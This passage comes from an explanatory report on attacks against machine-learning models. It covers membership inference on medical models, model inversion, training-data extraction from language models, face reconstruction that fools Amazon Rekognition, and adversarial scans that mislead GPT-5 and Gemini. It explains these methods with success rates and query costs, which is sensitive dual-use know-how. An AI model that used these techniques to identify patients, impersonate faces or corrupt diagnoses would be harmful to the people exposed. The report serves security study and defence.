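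An attacker could use a single public reference model instead of 200 models. Knolle and colleagues also used RMIA to attack two chest X-ray models from TorchXRayVision, a public software library, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. Their reference model was a third one from the same library, trained on Spanish X-rays. They didn't have to train anything, and the calculations could run on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. On 25,000 images from each dataset, the attack had an AUC of 0.61 against the CheXpert model and 0.65 against the MIMIC-CXR model. For each model, the members came from one hospital and the non-members from another, so part of this success may reflect differences between the hospitals' images. The researchers point out that a real attacker would often face the same mixture. Even so, the figures are not comparable with those from tests in which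 both groups come from one dataset.

### What the attacker has to know already

In most of these tests, the attacker already has the patient's record. Knolle and colleagues also tested attackers who had only part of it. The emergency model normally uses 64 features, and in one test the attacker had only 20 of them, including age, sex, vital signs and common complaints such as chest pain or a cough. In another, the attacker had one of the 12 signals that make up a full electrocardiogram. The attack generally became less successful, but some patients still had high AUCs. For the most exposed patients, basic facts that a relative or colleague might know can therefore be enough to reveal that their data trained the model.

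Someone who already holds a person's complete record may still learn something new by confirming that it was in a model's training data. MCML (2026), a machine-learning research centre in Munich, gives the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. The blood test alone doesn't show whether someone has cancer. But the training data would include only cancer patients, so an insurer who has a person's test result and confirms that it was in the data learns the diagnosis. Knolle told SINC that the same could happen with Huntington's disease, depression, or attendance at a specialised clinic.

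The harm therefore depends on whose data the developers used. An attacker who finds that someone's data was in the training set learns more about that person if the set covers a narrow group. If it covers everyone who had a chest X-ray at a large hospital, the attacker learns little more than that the person went there.

### How reliable an accusation would be

An attack's reliability also depends on how rare members are among the people tested. Suppose developers trained a model on 1,000 of a region's 100,000 patients, and an attack correctly flags half of the members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 500 members and 990 non-members, so about two-thirds of the people flagged would not be in the training data.

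Jebreel and Sánchez argue that many studies overlook this and therefore overstate the danger. They gave the attacker 256 reference models but didn't let the attacker set the threshold using the target's own training data, which a real attacker wouldn't have. When the target's developers took ordinary precautions against overfitting and 10% of the candidate records were in the training data, about 91% of the records that LiRA flagged for the CIFAR-10 models had been used in training. When only 1% were in the training data, the figure fell to 67%. The flagged records also varied considerably when the researchers repeated the procedure, although LiRA's ranking of records by vulnerability was more stable. These tests used photographs, traffic signs and shopping records, not medical data.

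Jebreel and Sánchez's results are compatible with Knolle's. The two researchers mostly averaged over records, which could hide a few highly exposed ones, and false accusations matter less for a patient whose two bell curves hardly overlap. They also accept that an unreliable accusation could still help an attacker choose whom to investigate further.

Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) showed in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that patient-level scores overstate the risk when researchers draw all their training sets from one fixed pool. The training sets overlap, so the models' scores vary less than they would if each model had fresh data. This makes the two bell curves too narrow, so they look easier to tell apart. If each model trains on half the pool, the measured variance can be about half its true value.

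Knolle and colleagues trained each model on half of the patients, so the training sets overlapped and the reported AUCs may be too high. The simplest correction doubles each variance, which would lower an AUC of 0.98 to about 0.93 and one of 0.95 to about 0.88. The real error is probably smaller, because some of the variation comes from randomness in training, which overlapping data doesn't reduce. In one of Jälkö and colleagues' tests, this correction went too far. Even with the full correction, an attack on the most exposed patients would work far better than guessing.

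All of these studies are audits, in which researchers attacked models whose training data they knew. None describes a criminal using membership inference against a patient. Knolle told SINC that he believes such attacks are feasible in the real world because they need few computing resources.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change a trained model. Imagine two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. Training involves random choices, so each dataset could produce many different models. The training method satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible models,

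P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε, also known as the privacy budget, sets how far apart the two probabilities can be. The number δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails, and Knolle and colleagues set it to one divided by the number of records.

If δ is negligible, an attack can multiply the attacker's odds that someone was in the training data by at most e^ε. The table shows how confident an attacker who starts with a 1% suspicion could become.

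| ε | Largest multiplication of the odds | Highest possible suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 17% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

A small ε therefore protects even the most unusual patient, whatever method the attacker uses. At an ε of 10, the guarantee alone rules out very little. Actual attacks usually fall short of the limit, so a model with a large ε may still resist them, but this is not guaranteed.

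Developers usually achieve differential privacy by adding noise during training. At each step, the algorithm calculates how each record in a small batch would change the parameters. It scales down any change larger than a fixed limit, sums the changes, and adds random noise before updating the model. The limit stops an unusual record from having an outsized effect, and the noise hides most of the effect that remains. Federated learning, in which hospitals keep their own data and share only parameter updates, doesn't give this protection by itself, because the attack works on the finished model.

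Knolle and colleagues trained models with different values of ε on the electrocardiograms and the mammograms. The attack was less successful against individual patients when ε was smaller. But at an ε of 1, the attack's AUC for some patients was above the maximum that the guarantee seemed to allow.

This happened because the researchers had applied the guarantee to single records. A patient with many records can influence the model through all of them, and the ε values add up. The women in the mammography dataset averaged more than 18 images each. If ε is 1 for each image, the limit for a woman with 18 images is e^18, or about 66 million, which is too high to offer meaningful protection. To protect such patients fully, developers have to treat all of a patient's records as one unit when they calculate ε. For the same ε, that generally requires more noise or less data from each patient.

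### What the protection costs

Researchers disagree about how much differential privacy reduces diagnostic accuracy. Knolle and colleagues cite recent work in which models with strong privacy guarantees performed almost as well as unprotected ones. In a review of language models in health care, *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (2026), Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues conclude that stronger protection often degrades clinical performance substantially. Jebreel and Sánchez consider some loss of accuracy inevitable and add that differential privacy requires much more computing.

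How well a protected model diagnoses depends partly on how carefully developers tune its training. Knolle's team tuned its protected models at an ε of 100 and reused those settings for every other value, so the models could probably have diagnosed better at small values of ε.

To diagnose rare diseases well, a model has to fit the few unusual records in its training data, but differential privacy limits the influence of such records. Knolle and colleagues therefore consider some trade-off between privacy and performance inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. A small drop in average accuracy could hide a large drop for the rarest diagnoses, just as a low average attack rate can hide a patient who is exposed. A hospital considering a protected model should ask for a separate accuracy figure for rare conditions.

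Simpler precautions can reduce the average risk without reducing accuracy. Jebreel and Sánchez used several standard methods against overfitting and started from a network already trained on a large general collection of images. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the share of training images that LiRA identified fell from 10.3% to 0.5%, while the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 97.0%. But these methods give no guarantee for any individual. The model that exposed 1 in 10 patients in the skin dataset had also started from a network trained on a general collection of more than 14 million photographs.

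### Model inversion

In model inversion, an attacker goes beyond testing for membership and tries to reconstruct features of the training data or of a person. In 2014, Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues studied a model that recommended doses of warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose depends partly on the patient's genes. They showed that someone with access to the model could work backwards from a patient's dose and other details to estimate the patient's genetic markers.

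Shokri and colleagues objected that estimating a patient's genes from their dose and the model is mostly ordinary statistical inference. The link between the genes and the dose holds for every patient, so anyone who knows it can make the same estimate about people whose data the developers never had. The estimates were only about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for others, and only that difference is attributable to those patients' own records. Leaving a patient out of the dataset would have done little to prevent the estimate, and any useful model of the dose would reveal the link. Patients may still object to a stranger guessing their genes, but the remedy would be to restrict who can combine the dose with the model rather than to protect the training data.

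Fredrikson and colleagues applied inversion to face recognition in 2015. The model they attacked had one category for each person. The attacker starts with an arbitrary image and keeps changing it to raise the model's confidence that it shows a chosen person. The result can be a recognisable face. Aroua and colleagues describe such results as images from the training data, but according to Shokri and colleagues they are closer to an average of the person's photographs. When Shokri's team tried inversion on a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose categories contain many different cats or trucks, the images showed no recognisable object. A pneumonia classifier also groups thousands of patients together, so inversion would be unlikely to produce any one patient's X-ray. Face-matching services usually return a match score instead of a named category, and rebuilding a face from such scores requires a different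 method.

Some medical results look more alarming but assume much more access. Subbanna, Wilms and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Vulnerability of Two Common Deep Learning-Based Medical Image Segmentation Techniques*, reconstructed brain scans from models that outline parts of the brain. The reconstructions were blurry, but with one type of network, 30 of the 40 resembled the correct patient's scan more than anyone else's. However, the researchers gave the attacker the network's compressed internal version of each training scan to turn back into an image. An ordinary API doesn't return that internal version, and the attacker wouldn't have the scan needed to produce it.

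### Extracting training data from language models

A generative model can sometimes return training data word for word, because its output has the same form as the data. Aroua and colleagues describe the basic attack, in which the attacker prompts a language model to write a large amount of text, then compares each passage's probability under that model with its probability under a reference model. A passage that is highly probable only under the first model may be memorised. This comparison is a form of membership inference, and it has to produce very few false alarms, since most of what a language model writes isn't copied.

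Models are much more likely to memorise rare and unique passages than common ones, and they can do so even without overfitting. In medical records, the unique passages often describe rare diseases or unusual case histories, which can identify a patient even after a hospital has removed the name. Knolle and colleagues note that researchers have extracted full training records from image generators as well. They also cite a 2025 paper in which researchers did the same with commercial language models trained to behave safely.

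The risk varies greatly between language models. Aroua and colleagues compare two earlier studies of membership inference. In one, the attack had an AUC of about 0.9 against small models that developers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on a narrow collection of text. In the other, it did barely better than guessing against large models trained on broad collections. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes is closer to the first case, because the notes are a small collection of similar documents. An attack's failure against a general-purpose model is therefore weak evidence that a hospital's fine-tuned version is safe.

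Models trained directly on health records can also leak facts without repeating a document. Becker's Hospital Review, in *EHR-trained AI could compromise patient privacy*, reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested how easily an attacker who already knew some of a patient's details, such as lab results, could extract more from a model. Patients with rare conditions appeared more vulnerable, even when the training data no longer contained identifying details. The researchers considered disclosing a patient's age or sex less serious than disclosing a diagnosis related to HIV or drug use, which could be harmful.

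## Reconstructing and impersonating faces from match scores

A face recognition model's match scores can expose someone's face even if no photograph of them was in the training data, because the scores depend on the photograph they enrolled with a bank, an employer or an airport. An attacker who can see how closely other faces match that photograph may be able to produce an image that the system accepts as the same person.

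### From a face to a decision

According to AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, Amazon's Rekognition service compares two photographs by first finding the face in each one, cropping the image around the head and turning it upright. It then converts each crop into a face template, compares the templates, and returns a match score from 0 to 100.

Developers train the model so that photographs of one person give similar templates despite changes in lighting or expression, while photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. A template often has 512 numbers, scaled so that it can be pictured as an arrow of length 1. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. For templates x and y, this is

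s = x·y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x₅₁₂y₅₁₂

Identical templates have a cosine similarity of 1, and perpendicular ones have 0. Commercial services usually convert this value to a different scale with an unpublished formula, so a Rekognition score of 80 doesn't mean a cosine similarity of 0.80.

The company using the service chooses a threshold and treats scores at or above it as matches. A login system normally also checks that the match is the person the user claims to be. A sample rule from AWS requires both a score that reaches the threshold and a match to the expected identity.

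A higher threshold lowers the false match rate but makes the system reject more genuine users. NIST estimates the false match rate by comparing many pairs of different people and counting how often the score reaches the threshold. It advises pairing people of similar age, sex and ethnicity.

Suppose an impostor submits n photographs of unrelated people. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

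1 − (1 − false match rate)ⁿ

With 100 tries, the chance of at least one false match is about 9.5% at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 0.01% at 1 in a million. Rekognition can work near the stricter rate. AWS reports that a testing laboratory, iBeta, set the threshold to 95 and found at most 1.2 false matches per million comparisons in any of six demographic groups. The test used high-quality photographs, and results with a doorway camera would probably be worse.

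AWS gives 95 as an example of a high threshold for verifying identity. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* recommends 99 where accuracy is important, and warns that even a score of 99 doesn't guarantee a match. A threshold's false match rate only measures how often impostors are accepted when they choose faces without seeing scores. An attacker who sees the scores can succeed much more often.

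### Why a score reveals more than a yes or no

If the attacker knows the template x of an image they submit, the score s gives them one linear equation in the enrolled template y. For example, if templates had only two numbers, and the enrolled template scored 0.6 against (1, 0) and 0.8 against (0, 1), the attacker would know that it was (0.6, 0.8).

A system that returned only accept or reject, with a threshold of 0.5, would have accepted both. The attacker would then know only that the template lay somewhere on a 30-degree arc of the circle.

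An attacker needs 512 independent equations to solve for a template of 512 numbers. In *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2025) used 512 scores to recover templates from two widely used face models closely enough to pass every time. A trial-and-error search was much less accurate even after 4,000 scores. The attacker in this test could submit any list of numbers as a template, which an ordinary API doesn't allow. Rekognition accepts only images and never returns a template, so its users don't know x either.

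*Scores Tell Everything about Bob* (Kim, Tan and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by using the similarity between well-trained face models. If one model places two faces close together, another usually does too. The attacker can therefore compute templates of their own images with a surrogate model and use the target system's scores to estimate where the enrolled face would lie among them. The equations are no longer exact, because the two models measure similarity slightly differently.

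The attacker still has to turn the estimated template into an image. They use an inverse model, a neural network trained on many pairs of faces and templates to generate a face from a template. The network wasn't trained on the victim's face, so it fills in the details from what it learned about other faces. The image only has to produce a template close to the victim's.

### From 300,000 queries to 100

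Earlier attacks started with an arbitrary face and changed it repeatedly, using each new score to choose the next change. A 2020 method by Anton Razzhigaev and colleagues took 300,000 queries per face and needed some information about the template's length. In *Darker than Black-Box* (2021), Razzhigaev, Kireev and colleagues recovered recognisable faces from similarity scores alone, which they believed was a first. In 2023, Park and colleagues reduced the number of queries to 4,000 by searching among faces that an image generator could produce.

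*Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) compared these attacks with its own and with a later method from *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025). The table lists the attacks by date. Their results use different measures, so only the query counts are roughly comparable.

| Year | Attack | Queries per face | Reported result |
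|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Razzhigaev and colleagues | 300,000 | Average cosine similarity of 0.90 |
| 2021 | Razzhigaev and colleagues | 50,000 | Average cosine similarity of 0.98 |
| 2023 | Park and colleagues | 4,000 | 96.25% accepted at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 |
| 2024 | Kim and colleagues | 100 | 13.9% accepted by Rekognition at threshold 90 |
| 2025 | Razzhigaev and colleagues | 20,000 | Average cosine similarity of 0.97 |
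| 2026 | Kim and colleagues | 100 | 92.8% accepted by Rekognition at threshold 99 |

The 20,000 in the 2025 row is the number of steps. Each step compares two images with the target, so the attack takes about 40,000 queries.

The 2024 attack cut the number of queries to 100 by abandoning the step-by-step search and using the same 100 images for every victim. The researchers chose images whose templates are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each score adds information that the others lack. Because no query depends on an earlier answer, the attack also avoids the query sequences that some providers look for as signs of an attack. It succeeded more than 20% of the time against Rekognition on three sets of photographs, and more than 96% against CosFace, an open-source system.

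*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for generating an artificial face that people would see as someone else but that the system would match to the target. The attacker chooses an attribute such as gender or race, and the method finds the face with that attribute whose template is closest to the target's. Given a woman's photograph, for example, it can produce a man's face that Rekognition scores as the same person. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the image matched the target and had the chosen attribute. With 100 images, up to 93.87% of attempts succeeded at Rekognition's default threshold of 80. At a threshold of 99, at most 13.7% succeeded in the main test, although some versions reached about 41% on a collection of celebrity portraits.

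### Why a higher threshold did not stop the attack

The 2026 attack succeeded even at a strict threshold, which those results had suggested might be enough to prevent such attacks. On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard benchmark of photographs collected from the web, Rekognition accepted 92.8% of the reconstructed faces at a threshold of 99. On two other benchmarks, it accepted 95.24% and 96.87%. The success rate on LFW was 99.83% at a threshold of 90, so the rate at 95 should lie between 92.8% and 99.83%.

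Kim and colleagues also attacked three open-source systems at a false match rate of 1 in a million. On LFW, 32.63% of the faces passed the most resistant system and 89.27% passed the least resistant. One hundred blind tries would succeed 0.01% of the time, so even the lower figure is more than 3,000 times what blind guessing would achieve.

A threshold sets how close an image's template must be to the enrolled one to match. At a false match rate of 1 in a million, unrelated faces almost never come that close by chance. But the attacker calculates where the enrolled template lies, so success depends on how accurate the calculation is.

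The researchers tested this by tracing what had gone wrong in the 2024 attack. Against one open-source system, its images had an average cosine similarity to the target of 0.33, well below the strict threshold of about 0.52, and only about 0.2% passed. They identified three sources of error:

- The surrogate and the target system disagree about how similar some faces are.
- A hundred scores cover only 100 of the template's 512 dimensions.
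- The inverse model generates a face whose template differs a little from the estimate.

When they used a single model as both surrogate and target, assumed a perfect inverse model and chose the best 100 directions, the average similarity rose to 0.64 and more than 97% passed. A hundred scores therefore contained enough information to pass the threshold, but the older attack had left much of it unused.

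The 2026 attack reduces each error. Its query images capture the main ways faces vary. It corrects for the surrogate's mistakes by measuring how the target system scores those images against one another, and it generates the final face with a more accurate inverse model. The table shows the effect on Rekognition with the LFW photographs.

| Attack | Accepted at 80 | Accepted at 90 | Accepted at 99 |
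|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 method, repeated in 2026 | 21.13% | 9.27% | 0.33% |
| With better query images and the correction | 99.67% | 98.20% | 56.10% |
| With the new inverse model as well | 99.90% | 99.83% | 92.80% |

The budget of 100 queries covers only comparisons with the victim. The correction requires another 4,950 comparisons among the attacker's own images, but the attacker makes them once and reuses the results for every victim. Since one request to Rekognition can compare a face with a whole collection, the researchers estimated the API fees at about 20 cents for the first victim and 10 cents for each one after that. At lower thresholds of 80 and 90, the success rate was close to 100% with only 60 queries.

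A company could raise the threshold until most of these images failed, but many of its real customers would fail too. On AgeDB, a benchmark that pairs photographs of people at different ages, the most resistant open-source system accepted 91.83% of genuine pairs and 99.90% of the attack's images at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. At the stricter rate of 1 in a million, those figures fell to 32.03% and 50.33%. The attacker has an advantage because they build their image from scores against the enrolled photograph itself, while a genuine user presents a different one.

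The strictest threshold for the open-source systems is uncertain. Kim and colleagues estimated it from samples of 4,096 people, or about 8.4 million pairs, so it depended largely on the eight or so most similar pairs in each sample. A few mislabelled photographs could have made it too high and the reported success rates too low. Good commercial systems also reject fewer genuine users at a threshold this strict. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that an algorithm ranked 112th in one NIST test, among more than 350 submitted, missed about 1% of true matches at a false match rate of 1 in a million.

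Training a model for a stricter threshold from the start may work better than raising the threshold later. The 2026 attack succeeded only 0.13% of the time against a prototype trained this way in the 2025 study. The prototype seems to arrange faces differently from ordinary models, which makes the surrogate a poor approximation of it. However, the researchers kept the same surrogate for this test, and an attacker who trained one in the same way as the prototype might do much better.

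### How close these tests come to a real break-in

The attack needs match scores for the enrolled person, which the researchers gave themselves access to. AWS's *CompareFaces*, the part of Rekognition they attacked, requires the caller to supply both images, so someone with their own AWS account can get scores only for a victim whose photograph they already have. Without a photograph, they would need a service that compares their images with the enrolled one and returns the score.

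The bank's app described earlier returns only a pass or a refusal. Even the bank's server might not have the necessary scores, because most of the attacker's query images would score below 80, the default cut-off for reporting. The bank's developers could lower that cut-off, and Kim and colleagues warn that insiders with access to the raw responses could carry out the attack. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that profile verification and features that find a user's look-alikes could also expose scores.

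Kim and colleagues sent their images to the API as files and didn't attack any deployed service. A fraudster at a bank or an airport would have to get the face past a camera, and printing or displaying it could change its template. They might also have to pass a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. Amazon sells one separately. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness*, it is designed to give low scores to printed photographs, full-face masks, and on-screen photographs or videos. The customer again chooses the threshold. Kim and colleagues didn't test their images against any liveness check, so 92.8% is not an estimate of how often a fraudster would get into an account.

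The images would also often fail to fool a person. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their reconstructed faces barely resemble the victims, even when Rekognition scores them above 99, so a human reviewer who compared the image with an identity card could stop the attack. The attack also reveals little about what the victim looks like. The slower searches reveal more. A face model that the 2025 search had not used was right on 92.23% of LFW pairs in which one photograph was a reconstruction, compared with 99.18% of pairs of real photographs.

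The benchmark photographs may not represent identity cards and selfies well, either. Clear frontal images could make the attacker's estimate more accurate, but they also let a company use a stricter threshold without rejecting as many genuine users. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

The 2025 study came closest to a real-world test. The researchers took selfies, generated faces that differed from their own in attributes such as gender, and used those faces as profile pictures on the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder. They then completed each app's live verification with their own faces and received verification badges. A liveness check would not have prevented this, because a live person was in front of the camera and the artificial face was in the reference photograph. The researchers also didn't need anyone else's scores, since they were matching the picture to themselves.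 Bumble and Badoo are publicly known to use Rekognition, while Tinder hasn't confirmed which system it uses. A romance scammer could use the same method to get a badge for a person who doesn't exist.

Neither the 2026 paper nor Biometric Update's *Alarming gains in face reconstruction from biometric templates made by researchers*, which covered the 2024 attack, reports a response from Amazon. When Kim and colleagues repeated the 2024 attack on a newer version of Rekognition, the attack's success rate at the default threshold fell from 27.0% to 21.13%. They attribute the drop to the new version, but don't suggest that Amazon changed Rekognition to block the attack.

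### Systems that return only accept or reject

Hiding the score makes an attack much harder, but enough yes-or-no answers can still reveal a template. Rahimi and colleagues treated the accepted templates as a ball with the enrolled template at its centre. In two dimensions the ball is a disc, and three points on its edge are enough to calculate the centre. For a template of 512 numbers, the same calculation takes 513 points.

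The attacker first tries faces until one passes. They then move away from it in various directions and use the accept and reject answers to narrow down where the edge lies. The researchers allowed 20 tries for each edge point, so the expected total is

1 / false match rate + 20 × 513

That gives 10,360 tries at a false match rate of 1 in 100, and 11,260 at 1 in 1,000. The recovered templates were almost exact. Rahimi and colleagues turned them into images, and the system they had attacked accepted at least 99% of these. They also tried the images on a different face model that had enrolled a different photograph of the same person. Between 33.6% and 80% were accepted, depending on the model and threshold.

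The researchers designed the attack for systems that keep templates encrypted even while comparing them. Encryption didn't help, because the attacker never has to decrypt anything and learns only whether each attempt succeeded.

This attack is much less practical than the 100-query one for three reasons. The attacker must be able to submit templates directly, for example by controlling the device that computes them. An API that accepts only photographs doesn't allow this. They also need more than 10,000 attempts on one person's account, so a bank that locks accounts after a few failures would stop them quickly. Finally, they must first find a face that the system accepts, so a strict threshold helps here, though it doesn't when scores are visible. At a false match rate of 1 in a million, finding that face would take about a million tries on average, unless the attacker already had a photograph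 of the victim.

### Stolen templates

An attacker who steals a template, for instance from a hacked database, can produce an image from it without first estimating the template from scores. Researchers call this template inversion. It requires much more access than a score-based attack, since most services, unlike Control iD's devices, don't return templates.

In an early version of the attack, Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017) trained a network to turn templates into faces, as described in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*. According to the comparison in the 2026 paper, 95.2% of the network's images passed at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Newer methods need less preparation for each system. In *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model*, Shahreza, George and Marcel (2024) used an image generator that others had trained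 on 42 million images, and added a small network to convert templates from other face models into a form the generator could use. Biometric Update reports that, with the small network trained on 10,000 images, success rates ranged from 66.71% to 95.69%, depending on the face model.

Shahreza and colleagues found that more accurate face models were more vulnerable to face reconstruction. An accurate model must record in its templates what distinguishes one person from another, and that information also helps an attacker rebuild the face. The reconstructed images could also pass other face recognition systems. A company whose templates are stolen can replace its model and enrol everyone again, but an image made from a stolen template may still work wherever else the victim has enrolled their face.

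## Making a model give wrong answers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often invisibly to people, so that a model gives a wrong answer. The attacker takes an input x that the model f handles correctly, such as a scan or a photograph, and adds a change δ. The attack succeeds if

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The definition needs the limit ε because without it, an attacker could replace a healthy person's X-ray with a sick person's, and the model's changed answer would be correct. Studies of images usually limit the largest change to any one value. A colour image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255, so an ε of 16/255 means that each number can change by at most 16, or about 6% of the range. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, such as "no tumour", and is usually harder.

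### Why small changes are enough

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Suppose a simple model rescales them to run from 0 to 1, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, and adds up the results to get the log-odds of disease. An attacker moves every number by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total. The total falls by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5, enough to lower the probability of disease from 68% to 32%. Random noise of the same size would typically move the total by only 0.004, because the increases and decreases would almost cancel out.

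Deep networks are more complicated, but close to any given image they often behave enough like this model for the same method to work. To know which way to move each number in the image, the attacker needs the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the model's output with respect to each number. Anyone with the model's parameters can calculate the gradient almost as quickly as the model can process an image, but a customer of an API has to find the right direction some other way.

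### Finding the change through an API

Transfer attacks take the fewest queries. The attacker uses the gradient of a surrogate model, which they may have copied from the target or downloaded, to design a change to an image, then sends the altered image to the target. This often works because models with similar tasks learn to rely on similar features, but the attacker can't be sure of the result in advance.

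Using several surrogate models makes an attack much more likely to succeed. In *ReFace*, Hussain, Huster and colleagues (2022) designed changes to photographs against one face recognition model and tested them on a model with a different architecture. The second model's accuracy at picking the right person out of 100 fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. When they designed the changes against six models that differed only in their random starting values, accuracy fell to 5.3%.

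If the API returns confidence scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient without a surrogate. They raise one number in the image by a small amount h, lower it by the same amount, and compare the two scores:

slope ≈ (score at x + h − score at x − h) / 2h

This takes two queries for each number, so one gradient for a 224 by 224 colour image takes 301,056 queries. An attack that recalculated the gradient 30 times would take about nine million queries. At 50 cents per thousand queries, the lowest price in Tramèr and colleagues' 2016 survey, attacking a single image would cost about $4,500.

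More efficient methods make this route practical. *FP-ZOO* (Seo and Jeon, 2025) describes how an early attack called ZOO estimates slopes for only some of the numbers. ZOO also searches for the change on a smaller version of the image, then enlarges that change. Estimating every slope once on a 32 by 32 version takes 6,144 queries. Even so, ZOO can take hundreds of thousands of queries. Later attacks don't calculate slopes at all. SimBA tries a random change and keeps it if the score moves the right way, and the Square attack does much the same with square patches. They use far fewer queries because the attacker only needs a change that helps, which is much easier to find than the best one.

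An attacker who sees only labels can search along the decision boundary. They start with an image that already gets the label they want, even if it looks nothing like the original, and blend the two to find where the label flips. Each query halves the range, so ten queries locate the flip to within about a thousandth of the distance between the images. They then try many tiny random changes around that point, and the resulting labels show roughly which way the boundary faces. They use this to move to a point that is closer to the original but still has the wrong label, and repeat the process.

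An early version, the Boundary attack, took random steps and often needed hundreds of thousands of queries. Seo and Jeon report that a successor, HopSkipJump, which works as described above, needs orders of magnitude fewer. For face recognition, Hussain and colleagues cite two black-box methods that need at least 1,000 and 1,700 queries per image. Hiding the scores therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it, as with model extraction.

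### Altered medical scans

*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, by Samuel Finlayson and colleagues (*Science*, 2019), makes the best-known argument that someone would want to fool a medical model. It points out that health care involves huge sums of money and that insurers were starting to use algorithms to decide which claims to pay. Some doctors and hospitals already choose billing codes and wording that bring in higher payments. If an insurer required a model to confirm a diagnosis before paying for a procedure, a clinic could alter the image it submitted until the model agreed. The researchers knew of no such attack in health care and presented the idea as an extension of existing billing practices.

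*A Machine and Human Reader Study on AI Diagnosis Model Safety Under Attacks of Adversarial Images* (Qianwei Zhou and colleagues, 2021) tested whether radiologists would notice altered mammograms. The researchers used an image generator to make cancerous mammograms look healthy and healthy ones look cancerous. A diagnostic model misclassified the altered images in 69.1% of the cases it had originally classified correctly. Five breast radiologists looked for the fakes and individually spotted between 29% and 71% of them. The generator had changed the parts of the image that matter for diagnosis, which is closer to forgery than to an invisible change. A radiologist who trusted such an image could therefore reach the same wrong diagnosis as the model.

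Newer research targets vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) tested a transfer attack called MedFocusLeak on six such models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are available only through their developers' services. They used 1,000 images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms, ultrasound images and photographs of skin.

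The attack first changes a few important words in the true report to make a false one. Another program outlines the part of the image that matters for diagnosis, which the attack leaves unchanged. The attack alters up to ten square patches of background until four public surrogate models represent the image similarly to the false report. It also pushes the surrogates to give more weight to the background and less to the diagnostic region. Pixel values could change by at most 16/255. In one example, a model that had described a possible brain tumour in an MRI scan described the altered scan as normal.

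The researchers measured success with a score they call MTR. A language model compares the target's report on the original image with its report on the altered one and gives a number from 0 to 1. It gives a high score if an important clinical detail has changed, and 0.2 to 0.3 if no meaningful detail has. It gives 0.1 or less if the new report describes a different kind of scan or adds unrelated medical information. The table compares MedFocusLeak with the best of five earlier attacks for each type of image.

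| Image type | Gemini 2.5 Pro, best earlier attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, MedFocusLeak | GPT-5, best earlier attack | GPT-5, MedFocusLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Skin | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Mammogram | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| MRI | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| CT | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

MTR measures how much the report changed, and the original report may itself have been wrong, so an MTR of 0.49 doesn't mean that the model misdiagnosed 49% of patients. Ghosh and colleagues don't give a score for querying the same unaltered image twice, which would show how much reports vary without an attack. The table leaves out ultrasound because the paper labels its GPT-5 results for those images "predicted" without explaining why.

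A second measure, AvgSim, uses a medical image model to measure how similar the altered image is to the original, with 1 meaning identical. MedFocusLeak scored about 0.85. The paper defines a third measure, MAS, as the geometric mean of the other two, but the MAS values in its main results are the two scores multiplied together. For one open model, MTR was 0.79 and AvgSim 0.85, so the geometric mean would be 0.82, but the table gives 0.67. The paper also describes the improvement on GPT-5 as nearly double the best earlier result, although its table shows an increase in MAS of only about a quarter.

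The changes were also somewhat visible. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior doctor, rated the altered images' quality at an average of 3.5 out of 5. A 3 meant the changes were noticeable but the image was still readable, and a 5 meant the image looked the same as the original. Smaller changes weakened the attack. Reducing ε from 16/255 to 8/255 lowered the MTR on Gemini from 0.48 to 0.34.

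*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) used a transfer attack on GPT-4.1 with 100 chest X-rays and also obtained wrong diagnoses. These studies show that keeping a model's parameters secret doesn't prevent such attacks. They are weaker evidence about the specialised diagnostic products that hospitals buy, because the closed models tested were general-purpose.

### Would an attacker bother?

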